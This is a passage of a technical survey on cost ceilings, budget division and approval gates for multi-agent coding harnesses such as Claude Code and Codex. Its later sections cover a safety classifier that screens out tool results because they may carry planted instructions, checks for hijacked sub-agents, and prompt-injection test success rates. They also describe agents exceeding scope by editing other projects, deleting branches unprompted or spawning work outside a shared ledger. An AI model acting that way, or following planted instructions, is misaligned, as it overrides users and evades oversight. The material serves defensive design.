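Checking the cost after each call is a common design, but it allows one call too many. Khan tested five existing tools on an agent that kept retrying a failing step, with a limit of 2 cents. Three counted steps instead of money, and two tracked the cost but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded the limit in all 30 runs, while a version that reserved money before each call never did. Khan had set the model to give the most predictable output, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and provide little more evidence than a single run. Better evidence comes from a further 160 runs with more varied output, in which reserving money first kept spending within the limit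 every time.

### Parallel calls and overshoot

A late budget check can let through one extra call for each agent running in parallel. Suppose a harness allows a call whenever the ledger shows money left, and deducts the cost when the reply arrives. If *k* agents request calls at nearly the same moment, the harness checks every request against the same balance, *r*, and allows them all. If each call costs at most *m* dollars, the agents can exceed the ceiling by as much as *km* − *r* dollars. This overshoot gets closer to *km* as the remaining balance shrinks.

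A Claude Code workflow can run 16 agents at once. If each makes a call costing up to 60 cents when the balance is almost zero, the overshoot can approach $9.60, so a $20 job could cost nearly $30. Requiring the balance to cover one full call helps only slightly, because all 16 calls would be checked against the same 60 cents, and the other 15 could still exceed the ceiling by $9.

Khan reproduced this failure with three parallel sub-agents. The harness estimated that each call would cost 31 thousandths of a cent, but each cost 23. All amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent.

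| Method | Limit | Sub-agents admitted | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the balance, deduct later | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Reserve from a shared balance | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Split the limit into equal shares | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Split the limit into equal shares | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

Each method's result was the same in all 30 trials. The version without reservations exceeded the limit because the program switched to the next sub-agent while waiting for the first reply, before the ledger had changed. Reservation prevented the overshoot but reduced the amount of work done. Two calls at their actual price of 23 would have fitted under the limit of 60, but two estimates of 31 didn't. Equal shares of 20 were too small for even one estimate, so no sub-agent started.

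A reservation prevents overshoot only if it is atomic, meaning the harness checks the balance and deducts the money in one step that no other agent can interrupt. With $2 left and a maximum of 60 cents per call, the first three agents reserve $1.80 and the other 13 have to wait or stop. *Agent libOS* distinguishes this from a check in advance, which rejects a call that would exceed the balance but sets no money aside.

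Khan also wrote a library in Rust, whose compiler can stop a program from using the same value twice, so a program that gives one budget to two sub-agents won't compile. A correctly locked counter in Python stayed within the limit just as well, so the library's advantage is that it doesn't rely on programmers remembering the lock.

### Setting the size of a reservation

To make a reservation, the harness must calculate the most a call can cost. Developers can set an output cap, which limits the reply to a given number of tokens. The maximum cost is then the number of input tokens times the highest input price that could apply, plus the output cap times the output price.

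At Opus 5.5 prices, an auditor's last call sends about 47,000 input tokens, which cost 23.5 cents if the harness has to write them all to the cache. An output cap of 18,000 tokens adds 36 cents, for a maximum of about 60 cents. Lowering the cap to 2,000 tokens reduces the maximum to 27.5 cents, so 16 calls without reservations could overshoot by $4.40 instead of $9.60. But if the cap is too low, the provider cuts off useful replies and still charges for them, and the agent has to try again.

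*Concordat* also reduces the output cap to the number of tokens left in the agent's budget. Khan warns that with some reasoning models, the bill can include hidden reasoning beyond the output cap. In that case, the harness also has to limit reasoning through a separate setting for the calculated maximum to be reliable.

Reserving the maximum cost of each call ties up much more money than agents spend. With a working cache, the auditor's last call costs about 3.4 cents, an eighth of the 27.5 cents reserved. Sixteen such calls would reserve $4.40 and spend 54 cents. The harness releases the difference after each call, so this affects agents only when the balance runs low. Some then have to wait, and the last of the money under the ceiling may go unspent.

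Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. A version that adjusted its estimates to past calls reserved a median of about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the input tokens first brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. In a live test of the default method with a 5-cent limit, the harness completed 22 of 40 small tasks and spent 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents couldn't cover another reservation of about 1 cent.

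A harness that can't reserve money can stop starting new calls early instead. To guarantee a $20 ceiling with 16 parallel calls of up to 60 cents each, it would have to stop starting calls once spending reached $10.40. The 40-file audit costs $16 and would not finish under that limit, so reservations are the better choice when available.

### Timeouts and lost replies

Retries have to draw on the same budget as the first attempt, because the provider may charge for both. The harness also needs a rule for handling the reservation when no reply arrives, because releasing it can push spending over the ceiling.

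Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two paid operations. The coordinator allots one each to workers A and B, and B completes its operation. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The controller assumes that A has failed and refunds A's share, which B then spends. A's original payment then goes through. The tree makes three payments on a budget of two, although the shares never totaled more than two.

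Zhu and Wang propose holding the money until the harness has proof of what happened. Their ledger has six categories: available, in transit between agents, reserved, quarantined, committed and forfeited. These must always add up to the amount issued. Quarantined money covers requests whose outcome is unknown. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the harness marks the money as forfeited and never makes it available again. They tested the design with automated checks of a formal model and with simulated crashes, but not with live models.

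*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) reports a run of a computer-operating agent under a similar policy. Of 221 model requests, 215 had confirmed costs, which totaled 12.1 cents, or about a twentieth of a cent each. The harness kept the reservations for the other six, which averaged 4 cents each. This raised the most the run could have cost to 36.3 cents, with the six unconfirmed requests contributing twice as much as the 215 confirmed ones. Keeping uncertain reservations is safe, but a few lost replies can use up much of a small budget.

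If the connection between agents on different machines breaks, neither side can tell whether the other has spent the last dollar in a shared pool. Zhu and Wang prove that both sides can safely keep spending only from shares that the harness handed out before the break.

### What the ledger has to include

A ceiling covers only the costs recorded in the ledger. Model calls cost money, including those the harness makes itself, for example to summarise a long history. So do web searches, rented computers, data services and tools that call other models. *Concordat* counts tokens and tool calls automatically, but it doesn't include model prices, so its dollar limit covers only the costs reported by the application built on it.

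The ledger can undercount even the cost of model calls. Khan describes usage reports from providers that omit costs, and streamed replies that the client cancels before the final usage figure arrives. A provider may also raise its prices while the harness still uses the old ones. Comparing the ledger with the provider's bill would reveal these errors, but only after the run.

The largest gap in a ceiling for one tree is that it doesn't limit work outside that tree. *FactGate* (2026) describes a system that limits how much data a task can reveal, with one ledger for the first agent and all its descendants. A second task for the same user has a separate ledger, even if it covers the same data. Spending ceilings have the same weakness, because five separate tasks with $20 ceilings can spend $100 in total.

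If a sub-agent launches a copy of the agent program by command, that copy would also have its own ceiling. A sub-agent could also schedule work to run after the original job has ended and its ledger has closed. To prevent spending outside the shared ceiling, the harness would have to pass the original job's identity to anything an agent starts and refuse model calls that arrive without it. This works only if agents have no other way to pay for model calls, such as their own provider key.

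### Whether a ceiling saves money

The best-known evidence that limits save money comes from another experiment by Ye and Tan. For each of 70 programming problems, one agent wrote a solution and another tested it, then either approved it or asked for changes. The pair attempted each problem twice, once with limits and once with fewer restrictions.

| | With the contract | Without it |
|---|---|---|
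| Token limit | 50,000 | none |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 3 | 6 |
| Prompts report the budget and progress | yes | no |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average model calls | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

With the contract, token use fell by 90%. The pair solved 37 of the 70 problems instead of 42. That difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size. Even with fewer problems solved, the pair used about 6,500 tokens per solved problem with the contract, compared with about 58,000 without it.

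The experiment can't show that the token ceiling caused the saving, because it changed the token limit, the number of rounds and the prompts together. The reported variance also suggests that no contracted run reached 50,000 tokens. One such run would have produced a variance of about 31 million by itself, but the variance across all 70 runs was 10.1 million.

Part of the saving probably comes from having fewer rounds, which avoids the long loops that make some runs very expensive. Tokens per call also fell by four-fifths, perhaps because the prompts encouraged shorter replies or because the conversations ended before they grew as long. To measure a ceiling's effect, an experiment would have to change only the ceiling and set it low enough to stop some runs.

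## Dividing the budget among sub-agents

The conservation rule keeps the sub-agents' combined budgets within the $20 ceiling, but it doesn't specify how to divide the money. A poor division leaves some agents with money they can't use while others run out partway through their tasks.

### Equal shares

Dividing the budget equally requires knowing only the number of agents. In the 40-file audit, holding back $4 for the orchestrator leaves each auditor 40 cents for both auditing and reporting. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) puts the cost of *N* equal sub-agents under one orchestrator at about *N*(*x* + 2*m*), where *x* is the work each one does and *m* is the size of each message. A fixed budget can therefore pay for fewer agents when messages are longer.

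This method fails when the parts differ in size. Suppose 20 of the files are short and cost 20 cents each to audit, while the other 20 cost 60 cents each. The average is still 40 cents, but the short files leave $4 unspent and the auditors of the long files stop two-thirds of the way through. The harness can return the $4 to the pool once the short audits finish, but the orchestrator then has to resume 20 stopped auditors, perhaps after their caches have expired.

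### Shares by expected cost

With shares of 20 and 60 cents, every audit would finish. The harness needs a cost estimate for each part, which it might base on file sizes or records of earlier runs.

Past spending shows how much each agent used but doesn't measure what the money achieved. If a reviewing agent tends to repeat work without making progress, a split based on its past spending will keep funding that repetition.

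### Shares on request

A sub-agent that has looked at its task may have more information about it than the orchestrator does, so the harness could let each one request its own share. The risk is that sub-agents will request more than they need, since they face no penalty for doing so. If all 40 auditors pad their requests to 60 cents, a $20 ceiling covers only 33 of them.

Current models seem more likely to ask for too little than too much. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate, partway through four kinds of task, how much more they would need. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on every kind of task. But the models had nothing to gain from a high estimate, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave when competing for money.

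### Shares that shrink with depth

Some harnesses give agents smaller budgets the deeper they are in the delegation tree, so an agent's depth is enough to determine its budget. htekdev's *Delegation*, the documentation for one such harness, shows a configuration with 20 rounds of tool use for the first agent, 10 at depth 1, 5 at depth 2 and 3 at depth 3.

htekdev presents the shrinking allowances as a cap on the worst case, but they are a loose one. With a fan-out of five, the full tree could use 20 + 5×10 + 25×5 + 125×3 = 570 rounds, and 375 of those would be at the bottom. The allowance roughly halves at each level while the number of agents multiplies by five. To keep the total for each level from growing, the allowance would have to shrink by at least the fan-out.

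Small allowances for the deepest agents also work only when tasks get simpler with depth. If the orchestrator delegates the audit to three group leaders, the auditors are at depth 2. Each would get five rounds of tool use but needs nine before its final report.

### A common pool

When agents share a common pool of tokens, nobody has to predict how much each one will need. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a pool that OpenAI added to an alpha release of Codex in August. The first agent and all its sub-agents share one budget, which by default counts each output token as 1 and each uncached input token as 0.1.

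Those weights only approximate cost. Vaughan says output costs three to four times as much as input for the GPT-5.6 models, which would imply an input weight of about 0.25 to 0.33. The same weights also apply to every model in the session, even if their prices differ.

A shared pool favours whichever agents draw on it first, as in Khan's test with four sub-agents. Checking and merging are the most likely to run short, because they come last. In the running example, an auditor would use about 9,700 weighted tokens, so a pool of 400,000 would have only 12,000 left for merging after 40 auditors had finished.

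A shared pool works much better as a reserve on top of individual allotments. Suppose each of the 40 auditors costs 40 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cents. Giving every auditor a margin of two standard deviations would raise the total from $16 to $24. But if the costs are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 10 × √40 = 63 cents, so a shared reserve of $1.26 covers two standard deviations for the whole job. The harness could allot 40 cents to each auditor, keep $2 in reserve, and set aside the last $2 for merging. The reserve would be too small if one fault, such as a broken search tool, made all the auditors expensive at once.

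### Spending where it helps most

None of these methods considers how much a phase of the work improves the result. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, tackle this for jobs with a fixed sequence of phases. Before the job starts, a model estimates the most that each phase can contribute, *a*, and how many tokens the phase needs to reach about 50% and 90% of its potential. Software converts the tokens to dollars and fits a curve,

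*f*(*x*) = *a*(1 − *e*^(−*bx*)),

where *x* is the money spent and *b* sets how quickly the benefit levels off. Reaching half the potential at *x* dollars implies *b* = ln 2/*x*, and reaching 90% implies *b* = ln 10/*x*. ZEBRA uses the geometric mean of the two.

A solver then finds the division with the highest total. At that point, an extra dollar must add the same amount in every funded phase, or moving a dollar between phases would help. The gain per extra dollar is *abe*^(−*bx*). Setting it equal to a common value *λ* gives

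*x* = (1/*b*) ln(*ab*/*λ*),

or zero for a phase whose first dollar adds less than *λ*. The solver adjusts *λ* until the shares add up to the budget.

Suppose a $16 budget must cover two phases, finding problems and checking the findings. Finding is worth up to 80 points, and the first $4 earns half of them. It starts by adding 80 × (ln 2)/4 ≈ 13.9 points per dollar, and this rate halves with every $4 spent. Checking is worth up to 20 points, and the first $2 earns half of them. It starts at 6.9 points per dollar, and this rate halves with every $2 spent.

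The first $4 should therefore all go to finding, which lowers its rate to 6.9. After that, the two rates stay equal if finding gets $2 for every $1 checking gets. Of the remaining $12, finding gets $8 and checking gets $4, which brings finding's total to $12.

| Finding | Checking | Points from finding | Points from checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $4 | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| $8 | $8 | 60 | 18.75 | 78.75 |
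| $16 | $0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |

If the budget were only $4, checking would get no money. That split maximises the points, but a user might prefer a few checked findings to many unchecked ones. ZEBRA has a second version that multiplies the phases' contributions instead of adding them, so one weak phase lowers the whole result. This version can still leave a phase unfunded if the model's estimate of that phase's contribution is low. A harness should therefore set aside money for any essential step, such as merging, before it runs the solver.

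### What ZEBRA gained

In the main test, agents worked on 150 programming problems in four phases: planning, breaking down the problem, writing code and refining it. The agents ran on two OpenAI models from 2024. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen ran each method 15 times per problem, with budgets based on what the same job cost without a limit. These are the average scores, out of 100, when the budget was half the usual cost.

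| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No limit | 57.2 |
| ZEBRA, multiplying | 54.0 |
| Shares in proportion to past spending | 52.9 |
| ZEBRA, adding | 52.6 |
| A model divides the money directly | 50.4 |
| Equal shares | 48–49 |

Dividing the budget according to past spending worked nearly as well as the better version of ZEBRA (*p* = 0.049 for the difference). Unlike ZEBRA, this method requires records from earlier runs of the same job. A developer who runs the same kind of audit every week could use those records to calculate the shares and get most of ZEBRA's benefit.

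The model that divided the money directly gave about half to refining, however hard the problem was. ZEBRA gave refining 30–45% on easy problems and 60–66% on harder ones. The direct method also put 30% of the budget into phases that couldn't use it, compared with 20% for ZEBRA. Giving the model the fitted curves and letting it choose the shares didn't help, so the solver matters as well as the estimates.

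In a second test, on questions that require combining several facts, the direct method gave 67% of the money to a quick first answer and only 11% to the final step of combining the evidence. It kept 82.9% of the score that agents reached without a limit, while ZEBRA kept 92.4%. Dividing the money equally among the three phases worked as well as ZEBRA here, because the phases contributed about equally.

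These budgets excluded the cost of estimating the curves, which was about a third of the money at the half-cost level. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen charged it to the same budget, ZEBRA still led the direct method by 1.4 points on programming at 80% of the usual cost. On the question-answering test at half cost, its advantage was no longer statistically significant. But the jobs cost only a cent or two each, and the price of an estimate is roughly fixed, so that price would hardly matter in a $20 audit. The harder problem is that ZEBRA, like an early check of the whole plan, only works if the phases are known in advance.

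### Choosing the models and the pattern

*BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the budget to choose models and decide how they should work together. It first selects the models with an integer program, an optimisation in which the quantities must be whole numbers. This step ranks the available models by strength and estimates the cost of one call to each. It then gives each model a weight greater than the combined weight of any group of weaker models that fits the budget, and maximises the total weight within the budget, with at least two agents.

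The experiments use two models, DeepSeek-V3 and the cheaper GPT-4.1 nano. A call with 500 input tokens and an assumed 300 output tokens costs 465 millionths of a dollar on DeepSeek-V3 and 170 on GPT-4.1 nano. A budget of 800 millionths covers four calls to GPT-4.1 nano, so that model gets a weight of 1 and DeepSeek-V3 gets 1 + 4 = 5. Two DeepSeek-V3 agents would cost 930, which is over budget, so the program picks one agent of each model, for a total weight of 6 and a cost of 635.

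The second step chooses one of four patterns: agents working in sequence, agents working in parallel, a worker with a critic, or a planner directing the others. Yang and colleagues trained this choice by reinforcement learning on recorded runs, rewarding correct answers, penalising going over budget, and giving a bonus for money left over after a success.

BAMAS's headline result is an 86% cost reduction on 500 programming problems. It solved 82.6% of them at an average cost of 529 millionths of a dollar, while MetaGPT, an existing multi-agent framework, solved 82.2% at 3,735 millionths. MetaGPT has no budget, so it is easy to beat on cost. A plain sequence of two DeepSeek-V3 agents is a tougher comparison. It solved 80.8% at 1,037 millionths, so BAMAS cost about half as much. On school mathematics problems, the saving was only 12%, with almost the same accuracy.

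BAMAS estimates costs in advance and doesn't enforce the budget during the run. In the worst test, 3% of tasks went over budget. Underspending was far more common. With a budget of 2,000 on the school problems, the average run used 543.

The trained policy never chose the planner, the pattern closest to an orchestrator with sub-agents. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the planner's high cost and the damage a bad plan can do. But the problems they used were short, so a planner had little to divide.

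### Whether agents keep to a budget in the prompt

A harness can also show an agent its budget and leave the pacing to the model. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen note that earlier methods such as TALE (2025) set a token budget for each question, but an agent has to spread its money over many steps.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave agents budgets of 90, 240 and 480 cost units on 72 tasks that needed only cheap sources. The table shows their average spending.

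| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

The agents spent more when their budgets were larger, but with the tightest budget, Sonnet and Gemini overspent by 36% and 29% on average. With the largest budget, Gemini bought unnecessary deep research on 19% of tasks. On other tasks that required deep research, GPT-5.4 bought it in only 3 of 115 cases, even with twice the money it needed.

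Regularly reminding an agent of its remaining budget can improve results without saving money. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a note after each tool result with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 10.3% to 12.8%. Liu and colleagues report a 31% cost reduction, but only compared with an agent that had no reminders and a limit of 100. With the limit kept at 10, adding reminders raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question. Agents tended to stop early without the reminders, and apparently kept searching with them.

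The same study's fuller system, BATS, also adjusts its plan to the remaining budget and checks each answer before deciding whether to continue. With 100 calls per tool, it scored 24.6%, compared with 12.6% for the basic agent. Part of that gain came from starting new attempts until the budget ran out. When BATS stopped at its first verified answer, it scored 18.7%.

Some of Anthropic's models receive a running count of the tokens left in their budget as they work. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer sets the total, which must be at least 20,000 tokens. The feature was still in beta in mid-2026, and Claude Code didn't support it. Anthropic calls the budget a soft hint, and the model may exceed it to finish an action. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task or drastically reduce its scope.

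The countdown doesn't track the bill either, because it counts each new token once, while the provider charges for the accumulated context at every call. One of the auditors would use up about 27,500 tokens of its countdown while sending 335,000 input tokens. For the model to see a dollar figure, the harness has to supply it. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown* describes a harness that puts the remaining tokens, dollars and steps at the top of every message.

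In Codex's shared token pool, the reminders show how many tokens remain for the whole session. A sub-agent that sees 16,000 tokens left can't tell from that number whether it is the only one still working or one of six.

### Stopping with something to show

An agent that runs out of money in the middle of a tool call may return nothing, which wastes everything it spent. To prevent this, the harness must reserve enough money for a final report. An auditor with 47,000 tokens of context can write a 1,500-token report for about 5 cents if its cache is still valid, or 27 cents if the cache has expired. An ordinary call late in the audit costs about 3 cents. The auditor should therefore stop investigating when it has about 9 cents left, or earlier if the cache might expire while it waits for something.

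Codex has a version of this for long-running goals. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) reports that the harness adds a prompt when the token budget runs out. Shi's *codex source dive goals* paraphrases the prompt as telling the model to start no substantive new work and to summarise the attempts so far, the evidence, any obstacles and the best next step. The harness then needs to give the model one more call to write that summary.

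The common pool in Codex offers less protection. When it runs out, each agent finishes its current response and stops. Vaughan thinks this lets agents save pending files and end cleanly, but the last response could also be a request to read another file. Only an agent that acted on an earlier reminder is sure to have written up its work.

Some runs should stop well before they use up their budget. On tasks that eventually failed, the models that Lin and colleagues tested still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask the model at every step.

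A partial report should also be labeled as partial. According to *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex marks a goal that ran out of budget as "budget_limited" instead of "achieved". In the audit, suppose an auditor reads 1,200 lines of a 2,000-line file, finds nothing and runs short of budget. If it returns only "no problems found", the orchestrator will list the file as safe. The auditor should report that it found nothing in lines 1 to 1,200 and didn't read the rest. The orchestrator can then use what is left in the pool to start a new auditor at line 1,201, or tell the user which lines weren't read.

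## What people are asked to approve

Someone has to decide whether an auditor in the 40-file audit may install a package or send its findings to an outside service, regardless of what the audit costs. Approval gates handle these decisions, and the gates in current products differ mainly in how much work a single answer covers.

### From one command to a whole session

The table shows what an approval can cover in Claude Code.

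| What the user approves | What the user sees | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The command or edit the agent wants to make | That tool call |
| A plan | A description of the intended work | The approach, though later tool calls still go through permission checks |
| A workflow launch | The planned phases, and the script on request | The run, though its agents' tool calls still go through permission checks |
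| A class of actions | A pattern, such as any command that starts with "python" | Every matching call, for the session or longer |

Agents can often start an ordinary sub-agent without asking the user for separate approval. As of mid-2026, Codex treated the user's explicit request for sub-agents as approval. Claude decides when to delegate, although users can ban particular kinds of sub-agent in their settings.

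Approvals for a class of actions are often much broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python command allows any program written in Python, including one that deletes or uploads files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules with the same effect. It doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval prompts.

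Users can also write rules that forbid actions, such as uploading files. Anthropic applies these rules in every mode, including the one that skips approval prompts.

### When one of the auditors asks

Suppose one of the 40 auditors tries to run the project's tests to confirm a flaw. The harness first determines the auditor's permission mode, the setting that controls which actions need approval. If the main session accepts edits automatically, uses a classifier or bypasses prompts, Anthropic makes every sub-agent run in that same mode, even if the sub-agent's own definition sets a stricter one. Giving a reviewer a cautious mode therefore adds no protection in a session that bypasses prompts. Removing the reviewer's editing and shell tools is more reliable. If the main session requests approval for each action, the auditor can use its own mode, unless that mode bypasses prompts.

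If running the tests needs approval, a prompt appears in the main session with the name of the sub-agent that requested it. The user can approve the call, or press Escape to deny it without stopping the auditor.

The user may also be able to give a lasting answer, such as permission for the rest of the session. Claude Code then applies it to the whole session, including the main conversation, so a user who has looked at one auditor's request has also answered for the other 39 auditors and the orchestrator. This saves a lot of clicking, but the user may not realise how widely the answer applies.

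Agents can't approve each other's requests, and no message from an agent counts as the user's approval. The harness labels each sub-agent's report to tell the orchestrator that any approval claimed in it has no authority. Otherwise, the orchestrator could act on a false approval that an auditor had picked up from a web page and included in its report.

Sub-agents in OpenAI's Codex inherit the restrictions and approval choices in force when they start. Each approval request is labeled with the thread it came from. The user can open that thread before answering, which helps when the request can't be understood without seeing the sub-agent's earlier work. If nobody is there to answer, the action fails and the error goes back to the parent agent.

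People may not have time to read the context, even when it is available. With 20 auditors running at once, the audit takes about eight minutes, so one question from each auditor would mean a prompt about every 12 seconds. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained of a similar rate with ordinary agent use: "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said it was impossible to perceive what sub-agents were doing or what instructions they had.

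### The approval before a workflow starts

Users can approve a whole workflow before it begins. In the command-line version of Claude Code, the prompt shows the planned phases and lets the user start the run, read the script or cancel. The desktop app shows the workflow's name, its phases and a caution about token use. Anthropic describes no dollar figure or token estimate on either screen. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* warns that workflows use substantially more tokens than a typical session, but gives no amount.

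A user who already knew that each auditor costs 40 cents could read the script, see that it starts 40 auditors, and calculate the total. Anthropic suggests running the workflow on a small part of the job first. The warning about unusually large runs appears only after the launch, and not at all in sessions with ultracode on.

For a saved workflow, the user can choose not to see the launch prompt again in that project. This choice applies to the workflow's name, but the workflow can take a different list of files each time. Someone who approves a 40-file audit for $16 and chooses this option could later run the same workflow on 900 files for $360 without seeing another launch prompt.

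Whether the prompt appears depends on the permission mode, and it never appears when Claude Code runs without an interactive session. When there is no prompt, a rule, a classifier or the surrounding application has to approve the launch, and one short rule can approve every workflow.

### How carefully people read the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of prompts that users accepted at 93% in March 2026, and the company's August figure was 97%. An attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Measuring attention requires deliberately inserting a request that users should refuse.

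Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced the text of one approval prompt, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so developers protecting their own code might do better. The fall from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate fatigue, since people who click through prompts quickly would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing the prompts. Even so, a 17% refusal rate near the start of a session is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

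Independent surveys also find a lot of inattention, though their data is self-reported. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so a harness shouldn't treat it as a preference and start approving similar requests automatically.

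Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review agents' actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review approval requests less closely.

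Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Something the survey didn't measure probably explains it, since learning about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless.

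Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they gain experience, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's report on Anthropic's usage data. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Watching and interrupting can be a sensible replacement for approval prompts with one agent. It is much harder with 20, and 58% of Wu and colleagues' respondents already found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across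 files, sessions or agents.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a second model approves or blocks each risky action.

As Anthropic described the system in March, the harness allows file reads and searches without sending them to the classifier, along with edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. Shell commands, web requests and requests to start a sub-agent go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool results because they might contain planted instructions.

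The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, so it wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same evidence, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. A blocked agent gets the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval.

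Those fixed limits may not suit large workflows. If 1,000 sub-agents each ran nine harmless shell commands, a 0.4% error rate would produce 36 mistaken blocks. If the harness counted them all towards one session's total, it would start asking the user for approval long before the job finished.

Delegation creates another problem for the classifier, because a sub-agent's brief appears where the user's message would normally be. If the orchestrator decides on its own to delete some old branches and delegates the job, the deletion looks like the user's request to anyone checking the sub-agent. Anthropic therefore runs a check when the orchestrator hands over the work, while it is still clear that the idea came from an agent. A second check covers the sub-agent's whole history when it finishes, in case something it read hijacked it. The first check can refuse the delegation, but the second only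 adds a warning to the report. In a workflow, the harness also marks the briefs as script-generated, so the classifier doesn't treat them as the user's words.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through. Having the same people review everything the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

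Real mistakes are harder to catch than planted ones. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

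Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In a model's grading, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, though, so the gap may partly reflect different users doing different work.

Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested both products against instructions hidden in the material that agents read. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference seems to come from the models, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with approval prompts bypassed. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Auto-review gives a better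 measure of the reviewer itself, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the model had full access and no review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

Neither the tests nor the rules address cost. Anthropic's default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources and bypassing other people's review, so an orchestrator that starts 900 harmless auditors doesn't break any of them.

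### Fewer approvals or more

The best argument for asking less often is that people seem to engage more with larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. But people often reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in one. An experiment like the one with swapped commands could test this using plans.

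Larger approvals also suit delegation because harm can come from a combination of actions. For example, an auditor agent might read a configuration file that contains passwords, and another agent might then post a report to an outside service. Each request may look fine by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a request to the relevant earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. In a delegation tree, the harness would have to gather those actions from several agents.

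The argument against broad approvals is that nobody knows at the start everything an agent will try to do. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Broad approval also causes Anthropic's classifier to make mistakes, since a vague instruction can seem to cover almost anything.

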